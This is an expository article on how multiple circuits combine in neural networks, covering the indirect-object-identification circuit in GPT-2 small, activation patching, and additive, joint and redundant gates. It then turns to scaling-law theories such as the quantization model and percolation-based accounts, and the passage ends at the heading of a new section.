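# Multiple circuits for one behaviour in neural networks, and whether scaling can compose them

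## What a circuit is, and five ways several circuits can produce one behaviour

In neural network research, a circuit is a small part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. One circuit might work out which of two people in a sentence received a drink, and another might continue a repeated sequence of words. Researchers study circuits as part of mechanistic interpretability, a field in which they try to reverse-engineer trained networks by working out what procedures the millions or billions of learned numbers implement.

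Many behaviours depend on more than one circuit, and how the circuits fit together affects what happens when developers make a network larger. If each new circuit helps on its own, abilities should improve steadily with size. If a behaviour needs two circuits at once, a model that has only one of them may not show the behaviour at all. If a larger network can chain circuits it already has, it may answer kinds of questions that its training never covered directly.

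### The network as a graph

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Interpretability researchers call this list the residual stream, and the usual description of it comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel that runs through the whole model. The stream starts with an initial code for the token, and each component then reads the stream, computes something and adds its result back.

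Components come in two main kinds. An attention head moves information between positions in the text: at each token it gives weight to ("attends to") certain earlier tokens and copies something from them. An MLP block transforms the information at a single position. If x is the state of the stream before a layer, the state after it is

x + (sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads) + (output of its MLP block).

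Because components add to the stream and do not overwrite it, a head in layer 9 can still read what a head in layer 2 wrote. The network is therefore a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge from each component to any later one that can read its output. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate, found that layers in the two models it analysed write features into small subspaces of the stream, which later layers read. Two distant components can therefore have a nearly private channel within the shared stream.

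In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) write the network as a graph G = (N, E), with nodes N and edges E. They define a circuit as a subgraph C, a sparse selection of those nodes and edges that preserves the model's behaviour on a task. The task has no formal definition, so researchers pick a concept, such as addition, and build a set of examples to represent it.

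### Interfering with one component at a time

For example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied a task they called indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each and is tiny by present standards. They gave the model unfinished sentences, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and checked whether it continued with "Mary".

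Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as likely as "John", and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. But the right name's average probability was only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the model, probably because the right name had to outscore every other token, not just the other name.

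To learn which components produce the answer, researchers ablate them, which means replacing a component's signal with something uninformative and seeing what changes. The results depend on the replacement. Using zero is arbitrary, since later components may rely on the signal's usual level, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it. They instead used the signal's average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removes information about which name plays which role and keeps the rest. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) records the objection that zeros and averages both push a network into states that no real input would produce.

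Activation patching avoids much of this problem by copying a component's signal from a run on another, real input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions:

- Noising starts from a clean prompt, on which the model gets the answer right, and inserts a signal from a corrupted prompt, for example one in which Alice and not John gives the drink. If the answer breaks, the model needed that signal.
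- Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and inserts a signal from the clean one. If the right answer returns, that signal was enough to restore it.

A component can pass one test and fail the other. Patching also finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about which country the person leads. The swap reveals components that process the person but misses those that establish that the answer should be a country.

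### The IOI circuit, step by step

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a version of the method in which the patched signal reaches only chosen receivers. This separates direct influence from influence through other heads. They identified 26 heads in seven groups. On the sentence about Mary and John, the main groups work as follows.

1. At "went", two previous-token heads write into the stream that the token just before was "John".
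2. At the second "John", two induction heads attend to "went", because the stream there now holds a record that "John" preceded it. Two duplicate-token heads take a shorter route and attend straight from the second "John" to the first. Both groups write that "John" is a repeat, and where it first stood.
3. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject, here John) attend to the second "John" and pick up this record. Their output steers the next group's attention away from John.
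4. Also at "to", three name-mover heads attend to the names in the sentence and copy what they attend to into the output. With John suppressed, most of their attention falls on Mary, and "Mary" comes out.

Several checks support this account. Wang and colleagues computed what a name mover would write if it attended to a single name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. If the circuit works by finding the repeated name, a second mention of Mary should also disrupt it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about Mary having a good day, GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The account leaves out the MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on these when they built the circuit, yet ablating all of them after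 the first layer destroys the behaviour.

The groups form a chain in which previous-token heads feed induction heads, which feed S-inhibition heads, which feed name movers. We could call this one circuit with four stages or four small circuits in a row, and the graph doesn't determine which is correct. The relations below hold both between components inside a circuit and between whole circuits.

### Faithfulness and completeness

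Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Rai and colleagues score this as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, G the full network, C the circuit running alone and ∅ the empty circuit, with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full network, and 0 means that it does no better than nothing. Scores above 1 are possible, when a circuit outperforms the network that contains it. Wang and colleagues used a plainer measure, the gap between the two logit differences. Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the effect.

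A faithful circuit can still miss much of how a network does a task. If a network contains two identical circuits and either can do the job, a researcher who finds only one gets a perfect faithfulness score but misses the other. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, which requires that removing any subset K of the circuit leave similar performance whether K is removed from the circuit or from the full network. That is, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K, where F is the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the full model. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they had to sample. The gaps were small for random subsets and for whole groups of heads, but a search for the worst case found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the whole effect. The network therefore has ways of doing the task that the 26 heads do not capture.

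*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler check from earlier work, which is to delete the circuit from the network and measure how well the rest performs. If the rest still does well, the circuit was incomplete.

### Five relations

Circuits are additive when their separate contributions to the result add up. The S-inhibition heads are a clear example. Their output carries two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. Wang and colleagues patched in every combination of position signal P (1 if correct, −1 if inverted) and name signal T (1 if correct, 0 if random, −1 if inverted). The logit difference was close to 2.31P + 0.99T, with an average error of 7% of the baseline. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal, and each has its effect without the other.

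Opposing circuits also combine by addition, but one contribution is negative. GPT-2 small has two "negative" name movers, which copy names as reliably as the ordinary kind but lower the copied name's score. Wang and colleagues suspect that these heads hedge against confident mistakes, though they did not test this. Negative contributions can make faithfulness scores misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a circuit with half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones can look like a full recovery. This may have happened in Wang and colleagues' IOI study, where a cruder circuit without negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the more careful circuit, but was much easier to show incomplete.

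In a joint relation (AND), the behaviour requires every circuit involved. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds only to the two words together. Removing either word stops the model from producing "Prize".

In the redundant relation (OR), by contrast, any one of the circuits is enough to produce the behaviour, so losing one can have no noticeable effect. In the IOI task, for instance, backup heads take over the copying when researchers ablate the name movers.

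Two circuits are in series when one reads what the other has written, as in the IOI chain. Ablation alone cannot distinguish serial circuits from joint ones, because removing either circuit stops the behaviour in both cases. Joint circuits feed a common receiver and need not read each other, and path patching can reveal which arrangement a network has. In the "Nobel Peace" model, which has both relations, the head feeds the neuron in series, and the neuron needs the head's signal jointly with the word "Peace".

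Finally, circuits can be routed, so that different inputs use different circuits. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits fall into clusters. GPT-2 uses one circuit when the receiver's name comes first ("Mary and John") and another when it comes second ("John and Mary"). One of the name movers works in both circuits, but responds to different incoming signals in each.

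Rai and colleagues looked for routing more broadly. They wrote variants of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. For IOI the counts were 3, 14 and 4. The one-way transfers are hard to interpret because one mechanism could contain the other or the two could partly overlap. Even the pairs that transferred in neither direction had a median circuit overlap of 0.45 (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit). Routing in these models seems to be a matter of degree, with many components shared between variants.

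### Which components noising and denoising find

The additive, joint and redundant relations differ in how signals combine at a receiver. Chen and colleagues built a toy model that shows how this affects patching. In it, two heads, A1 and A2, feed a receiver, here called B. Each head sends 1 when it is on and 0 when it is ablated, and x is the sum of the two signals. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. B acts as an AND gate if it computes ReLU(x − 1), and as an OR gate if it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x). In the additive case, which Chen and colleagues call an ADDER gate, A2 sends 1.5 instead of 1 when it is on, and B outputs x.

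| Gate | Both on | Only A1 on | Only A2 on | Both off | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A1 and A2 | neither |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | neither | A1 and A2 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | A1 and A2 | A1 and A2 |

Noising starts with both heads on and switches one off. The AND gate drops from 1 to 0 whichever head is switched off, so both heads look important. The OR gate stays at 1, so both look irrelevant, although B would be off if both heads were off. Denoising starts with both heads off and switches one on. The OR gate then rises to 1 and the AND gate stays at 0. The ADDER gate changes under both methods. Patching B itself changes the output of every gate, so both methods detect it. Adding the separate effects of noising each head gives 2 for the AND gate and 0 for the OR gate, but the effect of noising both heads together is 1 for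 each gate. The separate effects sum to the joint effect only for the ADDER gate.

Most automated searches rely on noising, so they have the same blind spots. A greedy search tests edges in turn and permanently deletes the unimportant ones. If it tests A1 in the OR gate first, it deletes A1 because the output doesn't change, then keeps A2 because removing both would change the output. If it tests A2 first, it keeps A1 instead, which is one reason two searches can return different circuits for the same behaviour. Faster methods that estimate each edge's effect with all the others intact miss both A1 and A2.

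Chen and colleagues derive from this that the smallest faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate, since one working input is enough. The smallest complete circuit needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate, because stopping the behaviour requires removing every input to an OR gate but only one input to an AND gate.

To fix this, they run both kinds of patching and compare the results. They label edges that only noising finds as AND, edges that only denoising finds as OR, and edges that both find as ADDER. This at most doubles the compute needed for a search. The two searches should return about the same number of edges. Otherwise, ADDER edges that one search misses will be mislabelled as AND or OR.

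Chen and colleagues tried this on IOI in GPT-2 small with three search methods. They deleted 5,000-edge circuits from the network and measured the remaining accuracy, with lower accuracy indicating a more complete circuit. With EAP, a fast gradient-based method, accuracy was 29% after deleting the noising circuit and 9% after deleting the combined one. The improvement was smaller with EdgePruning, which learns which edges to drop (21% against 11%), and smaller still with ACDC, a greedy search (26% against 21%). On average, the combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising alone.

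They also removed one or two edges into the same receiver and measured how much of the receiver's effect on the output remained, using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Removing one edge cut the effect from 0.50 to 0.02 or 0.04 for AND gates, and from 0.28 to 0.27 for OR gates. These two results are weaker evidence than they look, because the edges were labelled AND or OR for behaving in roughly this way. The ADDER result is more informative, because edges that respond to both kinds of patching did not have to have additive effects. The full effect was 0.65, and the edges alone gave 0.32 and 0.36, which add up to nearly the same amount.

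Among the known IOI heads, AND gates mostly join heads with different jobs, while OR gates almost always join heads with the same job, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. ADDER gates contribute the most to the output, and the three name movers combine through them.

The number of gates found of each type depends on the search method. Among 5,000 IOI edges, EdgePruning returned 2,833 ADDER, 1,247 AND and 920 OR edges, while ACDC returned 1,477, 1,480 and 2,043. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method selects edges. ACDC keeps any edge above a threshold, while EdgePruning tends to keep edges that have a large effect individually, and the effect of an AND or OR gate is spread over several edges. So neither set of counts establishes how common each gate is in GPT-2 small, or whether the model is mostly additive or mostly redundant.

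The three-way sorting has other limits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that more gates may exist, such as XOR, which is active when exactly one input is on. An XOR gate responds to both noising and denoising, so their method would classify it as an ADDER. The method can also mistake routing for an ADDER. If half of the prompts use only A1 and the other half use only A2, then on average, noising either one removes half of the effect and denoising either one restores half. The averages would be the same if A1 and A2 each contributed half of the effect on every prompt, so telling the two cases apart requires testing groups of prompts separately.

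### What a scaling law measures

Claims about larger models usually rest on a different kind of measurement. A scaling law is a regular relation between a model's average loss and its size, its training data or the computing power spent on it. The loss on one token is a penalty for having given the actual next token a low probability: about 0.7 if the model gave it 50%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. Averaged over a large body of text and plotted against model size N, the loss usually follows a power law,

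L(N) = L₀ + aN^(−α),

where L₀ is a floor that no amount of scale removes and a and α are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in size shrinks the part above the floor by the same factor. With α = 0.1, for example, that part falls by about 21% each time.

The curve is smooth, but it is an average over everything the model predicts, so it can hide sudden gains in individual abilities. Suppose there are 1,000 abilities that each govern an equal share of the text, with a loss of 3 on that share before the model learns the ability and 1 afterwards. If each model in a series of 100 increasingly large models fully masters ten more abilities than the last, the average loss falls by 0.02 at each step, in a straight line from 3 to 1, even though each ability was learned in one jump. The line would be the same if the loss on all 1,000 abilities fell by 0.02 at every step instead. A narrow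 ability such as IOI barely affects the average in either case, because few sentences require it.

A gradual change can also look like a jump if the measure has a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda show this for patching at successive layers of GPT-2 medium. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference appeared as a large jump in probability, and the rank of the right answer changed only when its logit overtook a competitor's. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The same arithmetic applies when comparing models of different sizes. To tell whether a particular ability grows smoothly, one therefore has to look at that ability's own curve, preferably in logits as well as accuracy.

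## The view that scale adds independent circuits, which makes progress smooth

The simplest explanation of a smooth scaling law is that a larger model has every circuit a smaller one has, plus some more, and that each new circuit helps predict its own share of the text. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory with numerical predictions. They call the unit of learning a quantum, after Planck's discrete units of energy. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out a procedure, such as continuing a numbered list. In this theory, a model learns each quantum all at once, and the smooth scaling curve is the average of these jumps.

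### From frequencies to a power law

The theory has three hypotheses.

1. Many prediction problems break down into separate quanta. A network has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't, and its performance depends on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Scale only decides how far down the list the network gets.
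3. The frequencies with which the quanta come into use follow a power law, much as word frequencies do under Zipf's law.

The rest is arithmetic. Rank the quanta from most to least used, and let p_k be the share of tokens whose prediction uses the quantum of rank k. The third hypothesis sets

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each token uses one quantum, and that learning this quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

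L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

The second bracket is the share of text that depends on quanta the model lacks. It is roughly proportional to the integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity, which is n^(−α)/α, so

L_n − a ∝ n^(−α).

The left side is the reducible loss, the part above the floor. The loss falls more and more slowly because each new quantum is relevant to less text than the one before. Treating a and b as constant is a convenience. Michaud and colleagues also got exact or approximate power laws from other choices, including one in which lacking a rarer quantum raises the loss more.

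They assume that every quantum takes up C parameters, so a network with N parameters holds about N/C quanta and has a reducible loss proportional to N^(−α). For data, they assume that a network needs at least τ examples to learn a quantum. About D·p_k of the D examples in a training set use quantum k, so the last quantum learned is the quantum n for which D·p_n = τ. That gives n ∝ D^(1/(α+1)) and a reducible loss proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)). The exponent for training steps is the same if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

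Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 for parameters in one family of language models. Since 10^(−0.083) is about 0.83, ten times the parameters cuts the reducible loss by about 17%, even though the larger model has ten times as many quanta. Halving the reducible loss would take about 4,200 times the parameters. Ten times the data adds fewer quanta, giving 8.4 times as many, and cuts the reducible loss by about 16%.

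The theory also explains why some benchmarks improve steadily and others suddenly. A task improves gradually if it draws on quanta spread widely along the list, and suddenly if it depends on one quantum or on several with neighbouring ranks. In principle, someone could forecast the model size at which a skill will appear by estimating how often that skill helps to predict the training text.

### A task designed to have quanta

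Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on multitask sparse parity, an artificial problem in which they knew what the quanta were. Each input is a string of 500 control bits followed by 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it routes the input to one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three task bits, and the answer is whether those three bits contain an odd or even number of ones. With α set to 0.4, the most common subtask appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

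They trained small networks with one hidden layer, varying the layer's width from 10 to 500 neurons and the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped. Networks above a rough threshold of size or data learned the subtask and those below it didn't, and common subtasks had lower thresholds. The loss averaged over all the subtasks fell smoothly, roughly as a power law.

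The exponents matched less well. For training steps, the theory predicted 0.29 but the measured value was about 0.45, because the time needed to learn a subtask grew as p_k^(−0.81) rather than p_k^(−1), so rare subtasks took less time than expected. When Michaud and colleagues varied α, the parameter exponent was below α for small values and above it for large ones. The data exponent was well above the prediction when α was small, which they attributed to stopping each run at its lowest test loss, before the network had learned every subtask it could. The number of subtasks that networks eventually learned did grow with data about as predicted.

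So abrupt learning of many separate skills can produce a smooth power law. But Michaud and colleagues built the first and third hypotheses into the data, and their result doesn't show whether text has the same structure.

### Token by token in Pythia

For language, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a suite of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens. The seven models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that encode the vocabulary. They fitted the exponent of 0.083 to the six smallest models and excluded the largest, which broke the trend.

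Some of the findings fit the theory well. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, as expected if each new quantum lets the model predict a further set of tokens well. But most of the average loss came from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, meaning that the model gave the right token a probability between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000. In the simplest version of the theory, losses should also cluster around two values, one for tokens whose quantum the model has and one for the rest, but the Pythia losses did not.

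The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it dropped at several. Borrowing from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if it depends on a single quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene, and polygenic if it depends on several. On this reading, most tokens in natural text are polygenic to varying degrees.

The formula for training steps predicts too high an exponent for Pythia. An α of 0.083 implies a step exponent of about 0.077, but Michaud and colleagues measured values between 0.037 and 0.06. For the sparse parity networks, the formula's prediction was too low.

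Michaud and colleagues' most direct search for quanta used gradients. A token's gradient measures how the loss on that token would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. If the model predicts two tokens with the same circuit, their gradients should be similar. They computed gradients in the smallest Pythia model for 10,000 tokens that it predicted confidently and correctly, then clustered the tokens with similar gradients. Many of the clusters made sense. Most involved predicting the same token throughout, but one collected examples of continuing a numerical sequence, with a different number to predict each time.

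If the clusters are quanta, their sizes should follow the power law in the third hypothesis. A parameter exponent of 0.083 implies a slope of −1.08 on a log-log plot of cluster size against rank. The measured slope was about −1.24, which Michaud and colleagues considered uncertain by 0.2 or more. The two values agree within that uncertainty, but this is weak evidence. When they ran the same method on sparse parity, where the true slope was −1.4, it returned about −1.1, an error larger than the gap between the predicted and measured slopes for Pythia. The 10,000 tokens were also not a random sample of text, because the selection excluded everything the model found hard and tokens it could predict by copying an earlier sequence.

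### Why "polygenic" means "additive"

Michaud and colleagues assume that everything models learn is discrete, and call this "probably our riskiest assumption". They concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation than a huge number of hidden jumps for the gradual improvement that seems typical of language models. They had only one training run at each size, so a sudden drop in loss on a token could also be luck, and averaging several runs with different random starting points might give a gentle slope. The drops are at least not an artefact of a threshold in the measure, since the curves track loss rather than accuracy.

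They also doubt that quanta are independent, and suggest that some might build on others in a hierarchy. This affects how to interpret polygenic tokens. If a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and scale only adds more, one quantum can lower a token's loss only once. A token that improves at three sizes must therefore use at least three quanta, and each must help as soon as the network learns it, whether or not the others are there. So the theory's claim that polygenic tokens are additive follows from its hypotheses, and nobody observed it inside the models. If a token needed all three quanta at once, its loss would stay flat until the network learned the last one, and the curve would look monogenic.

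Even when circuits add up inside a network, each one's effect on the loss depends on the others. Suppose a network is choosing between two answers that start out even, and two circuits each add 2 to the right answer's lead in logits. The loss is 0.69 with neither circuit, 0.13 with one and 0.02 with both. The first circuit learned therefore cuts the loss by 0.57 and the second by 0.11. The derivation gives each quantum a fixed benefit, b − a, regardless of what else the network has learned. The two signals in the IOI circuit that simply add in logits would break this rule. The loss could still follow a power law, but the ranking of quanta by usefulness would change as the network learned, and the second hypothesis requires a fixed ranking.

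### Single skills that improve gradually

A token whose prediction improves at several model sizes might also depend on just one skill, which larger models learn better. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, developed a theory in which this happens. The theory also gives a reason for the power law in the third hypothesis, which Michaud and colleagues assume.

Brill represents all possible inputs as points on a grid with many dimensions and draws a bond between two neighbouring points if the same rule gives the right answer at both. Points connected through a chain of bonds form a cluster, and learning a cluster's rule is equivalent to learning a quantum. Brill treats the bonds as random, on the grounds that the format of the input (how text becomes numbers, for example) has nothing to do with the structure of the world it describes. The cluster sizes can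 then be derived from percolation theory, the branch of statistical physics that studies such random connections. All clusters are small when bonds are scarce, and one giant cluster dominates when bonds are plentiful. At the threshold between the two, cluster sizes follow a power law. On a grid with at least six dimensions, the cluster of rank k has a size proportional to k^(−2), which corresponds to α = 1.

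The difference from the quantization model is in what happens within a cluster. Brill writes the loss from cluster k as

L_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)) · n_k^(−c/D),

where n_k is the capacity that the model devotes to the cluster, D is the cluster's dimension and c measures how good the model is at approximating functions. The first factor is the size of the cluster, as in the quantization model. The second means that a skill the model already has keeps improving as the model spends more capacity on it. With c = 4, Brill's value for a typical network with ReLU units, and D = 4, doubling the capacity halves the loss that remains on that cluster.

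The best allocation puts each additional unit of capacity wherever it lowers the loss most. At first all capacity goes to the largest cluster, but as returns there diminish, some goes to the second, then the third. When c/D is much larger than α, a model masters each cluster almost as soon as it starts on it, and the formulas reduce to those of Michaud and colleagues. When c/D is much smaller than α, the model uses nearly all its capacity to improve on a few large clusters. Brill's values give c/D = 1 and α = 1, on the border between these cases. Larger models would then add new skills and improve existing ones at the same time, and many of the curves that Michaud and colleagues read as polygenic could come from one skill each.

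Brill's tests mainly show that the algebra is right. They used simulated clusters and a simple method that predicts each value from the nearest known example, not a neural network. The method was also given the cluster each point belonged to. Over 50 random datasets, the results closely followed the predicted curves.

The percolation model's predictions are harder to match to real models. The Chinchilla study of language model scaling (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found a parameter exponent of 0.34, while the percolation model predicts 1 if capacity is proportional to parameter count. Brill notes that the prediction becomes 0.39 if capacity is instead proportional to the width of the language model's internal state. Which conversion is right remains unsettled. For data, the predicted exponent is 0.5, while estimates are 0.28 and 0.37.

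The gradient cluster sizes do not distinguish the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 from the Pythia exponent of 0.083. An exponent of 0.34 would imply a slope of −1.34 for the cluster sizes, while 0.083 would imply −1.08, and the measured −1.24 is equally compatible with both. The Chinchilla exponent comes from a fit with a separate term for irreducible loss, whereas the Pythia exponent describes the average loss itself. The practical difference is large, since with an exponent of 0.34, ten times the parameters would cut the reducible loss by 54%.

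### Jumps without indivisible skills

Abrupt learning does not need indivisible units either. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, wrote down a model of multitask sparse parity simple enough to solve with pen and paper. Its output is

f = Σ a_k·b_k·g_k,

where g_k is a ready-made function that solves subtask k, and a_k and b_k are two adjustable numbers that stand in for two layers of a network. Training only has to raise the product a_k·b_k, the strength of the skill, from nearly zero to its target value S.

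The product is what makes learning abrupt. The rate at which a_k changes is proportional to b_k, and the reverse, so while both are tiny neither moves much, and once they grow they speed each other up. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*, contrast this with a model that has one number per skill, in which every skill starts improving immediately and at its fastest rate. With two numbers, the strength R_k follows an S-shaped curve over training time T:

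R_k / S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1)·e^(−2η·p_k·S·T)),

where R_k(0) is the starting strength and η is the learning rate. Suppose that a skill starts at a millionth of its target, and measure time in units of 1/(2η·p_k·S). The skill takes 11.6 units to reach 10% of full strength and only another 4.4 to reach 90%. A skill that is half as common takes twice as long over both stages, so the common skills are nearly complete before the rare ones have visibly begun. This is the inverse relation between frequency and learning time that Michaud and colleagues assumed for training steps.

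From this model, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues derived the same exponents for parameters, data and time as the quantization model, and an exponent of α/(α+2) for computing power. They then fitted one constant, a slowdown by a factor of 22, to a real two-layer network that had learned a single skill. With no further fitting, the formula predicted when each of five skills would emerge during training in a similar network. With similar one-constant adjustments, they also predicted the effects of data and network size, and got an equivalent result over training time for a transformer.

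In this model, a quantum that seems to switch on during training is learned continuously, with a slow start. The model is discrete in size by design, because a model of size N contains the first N skill functions and no others. Skills are also independent by design. No two apply to the same input in sparse parity, so learning one cannot help or hinder another in the solvable model. The model's success is therefore not evidence about whether skills are independent in text, where the same word may depend on grammar, topic and a remembered fact at once.

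### Whether larger models keep the old circuits

The theories so far assume that a larger model does what a smaller one does and more. Michaud and colleagues raised the possibility that scaling "totally changes what networks learn", and left that question to later studies of what goes on inside networks.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits over 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Abilities and the components that support them appeared after similar numbers of tokens at every model size. This fits the quantization model, in which a quantum's frequency in the data determines when a network learns it. During training, the attention heads performing a function could change while the overall algorithm stayed the same, and both the algorithms and the types of components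 could recur across model sizes. A larger model may therefore use the same algorithms as a smaller one, but the specific components that carry them out are less stable.

Tigges and colleagues also found that larger models tended to have larger circuits, and that a circuit's size could fluctuate considerably during training while its algorithm stayed the same. This casts doubt on the assumption, used to convert quanta to parameters, that a quantum takes up C parameters in any model. If that number grew with model size as N^γ, the number of quanta would grow only as N^(1−γ), and the parameter exponent would be α(1−γ). With γ = 0.5, a measured exponent of 0.083 would mean that α was 0.166, and the clusters should have had a slope of −1.17. However, a circuit's size is only a rough guide to the capacity it uses, because circuits share components.

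These models were small by the standards of 2026 and may not be typical in their design. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares the circuits for IOI, induction and factual recall in Pythia and in Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Each attention head in a standard transformer such as Pythia computes its own description of the earlier tokens, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one. At comparable sizes, the circuits in models with grouped-query attention were more stable and much more concentrated in a few components.

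The same study found that, within the Qwen2.5 family, the circuits for recalling facts collapsed to a single bottleneck above a critical size instead of changing gradually. For this behaviour, at least, the larger models did not simply keep the smaller ones' circuits and add to them. The loss formula could still hold, because it depends on how many skills a model has and not on how the model implements them. Michaud and colleagues' stronger suggestion, that understanding a network might reduce to listing its quanta, would be affected more, because the list would need revising if scaling reorganised the circuits behind the skills.

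### The quanta law when data runs short

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to a new problem, predicting loss when developers have plenty of computing power but limited text. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text, from 100 million to 400 million tokens. They trained on the same text repeatedly and tuned each run to prevent overfitting.

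The usual formula, from the Chinchilla study, adds one term for size to another for data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/U^β,

where E is the floor, U is the number of distinct tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants to be fitted. Because the terms are separate, the formula implies that going from 100 million to 400 million tokens helps every model by the same amount. Xu and colleagues found that it helped the large models more.

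The quanta law, which they take from a 2026 article by Michaud, has this interaction built in:

L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α.

The bracket is one over the number of quanta that the model learns. In a small model the first term dominates, so the model has no room for the quanta that extra text would teach it. In a large one the second dominates, and the supply of text sets the limit. Xu and colleagues then generalised this to a law they call SoftQ, which has one more constant, ρ, for how sharply the limit passes from size to data:

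L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

With ρ = 1, it reduces to the quanta law. Xu and colleagues compared both laws with the Chinchilla formula and with a law by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), which discounts repeated text and surplus parameters. The table below gives root-mean-square errors in the loss. For the middle column, Xu and colleagues fitted each law to the three smaller amounts of text and predicted the results for the largest. The last column gives the errors from fits to separate experiments by Kim and colleagues.

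| Law | Fitted constants | All 20 runs | Predicting 400M tokens | Kim and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quanta law had lower errors than both older laws while using fewer constants, and its prediction for the unseen amount of text was about twice as accurate as theirs. This is probably the best quantitative support the theory has had from language models. But SoftQ's errors were lower than the quanta law's, by 36% on the full set of runs and by 60% or more in the other two columns. Also, ρ is a fitted number that does not come from the three hypotheses.

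The fitted exponent is also uncertain. For an infinitely large model, SoftQ reduces to a loss of 0.306 + 2.249·U^(−0.125), with U apparently in billions of tokens, which implies an α of about 0.14. At the floor of 0.306, a model trained on unlimited text would give the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 74%. The 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens had a loss of 3.35, which corresponds to a probability of 3.5%. Because the floor is so far below any measured loss, a slightly different curve could fit nearly as well and give a very different α.

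The comparison supports the idea that model size and data limit the same thing, so a shortage of one makes more of the other less useful. That thing could be the number of discrete quanta or, as in Brill's theory, how finely a model handles skills that improve by degrees, and the average loss does not distinguish between them.

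## The view that behaviours needing several circuits at once appear late and suddenly

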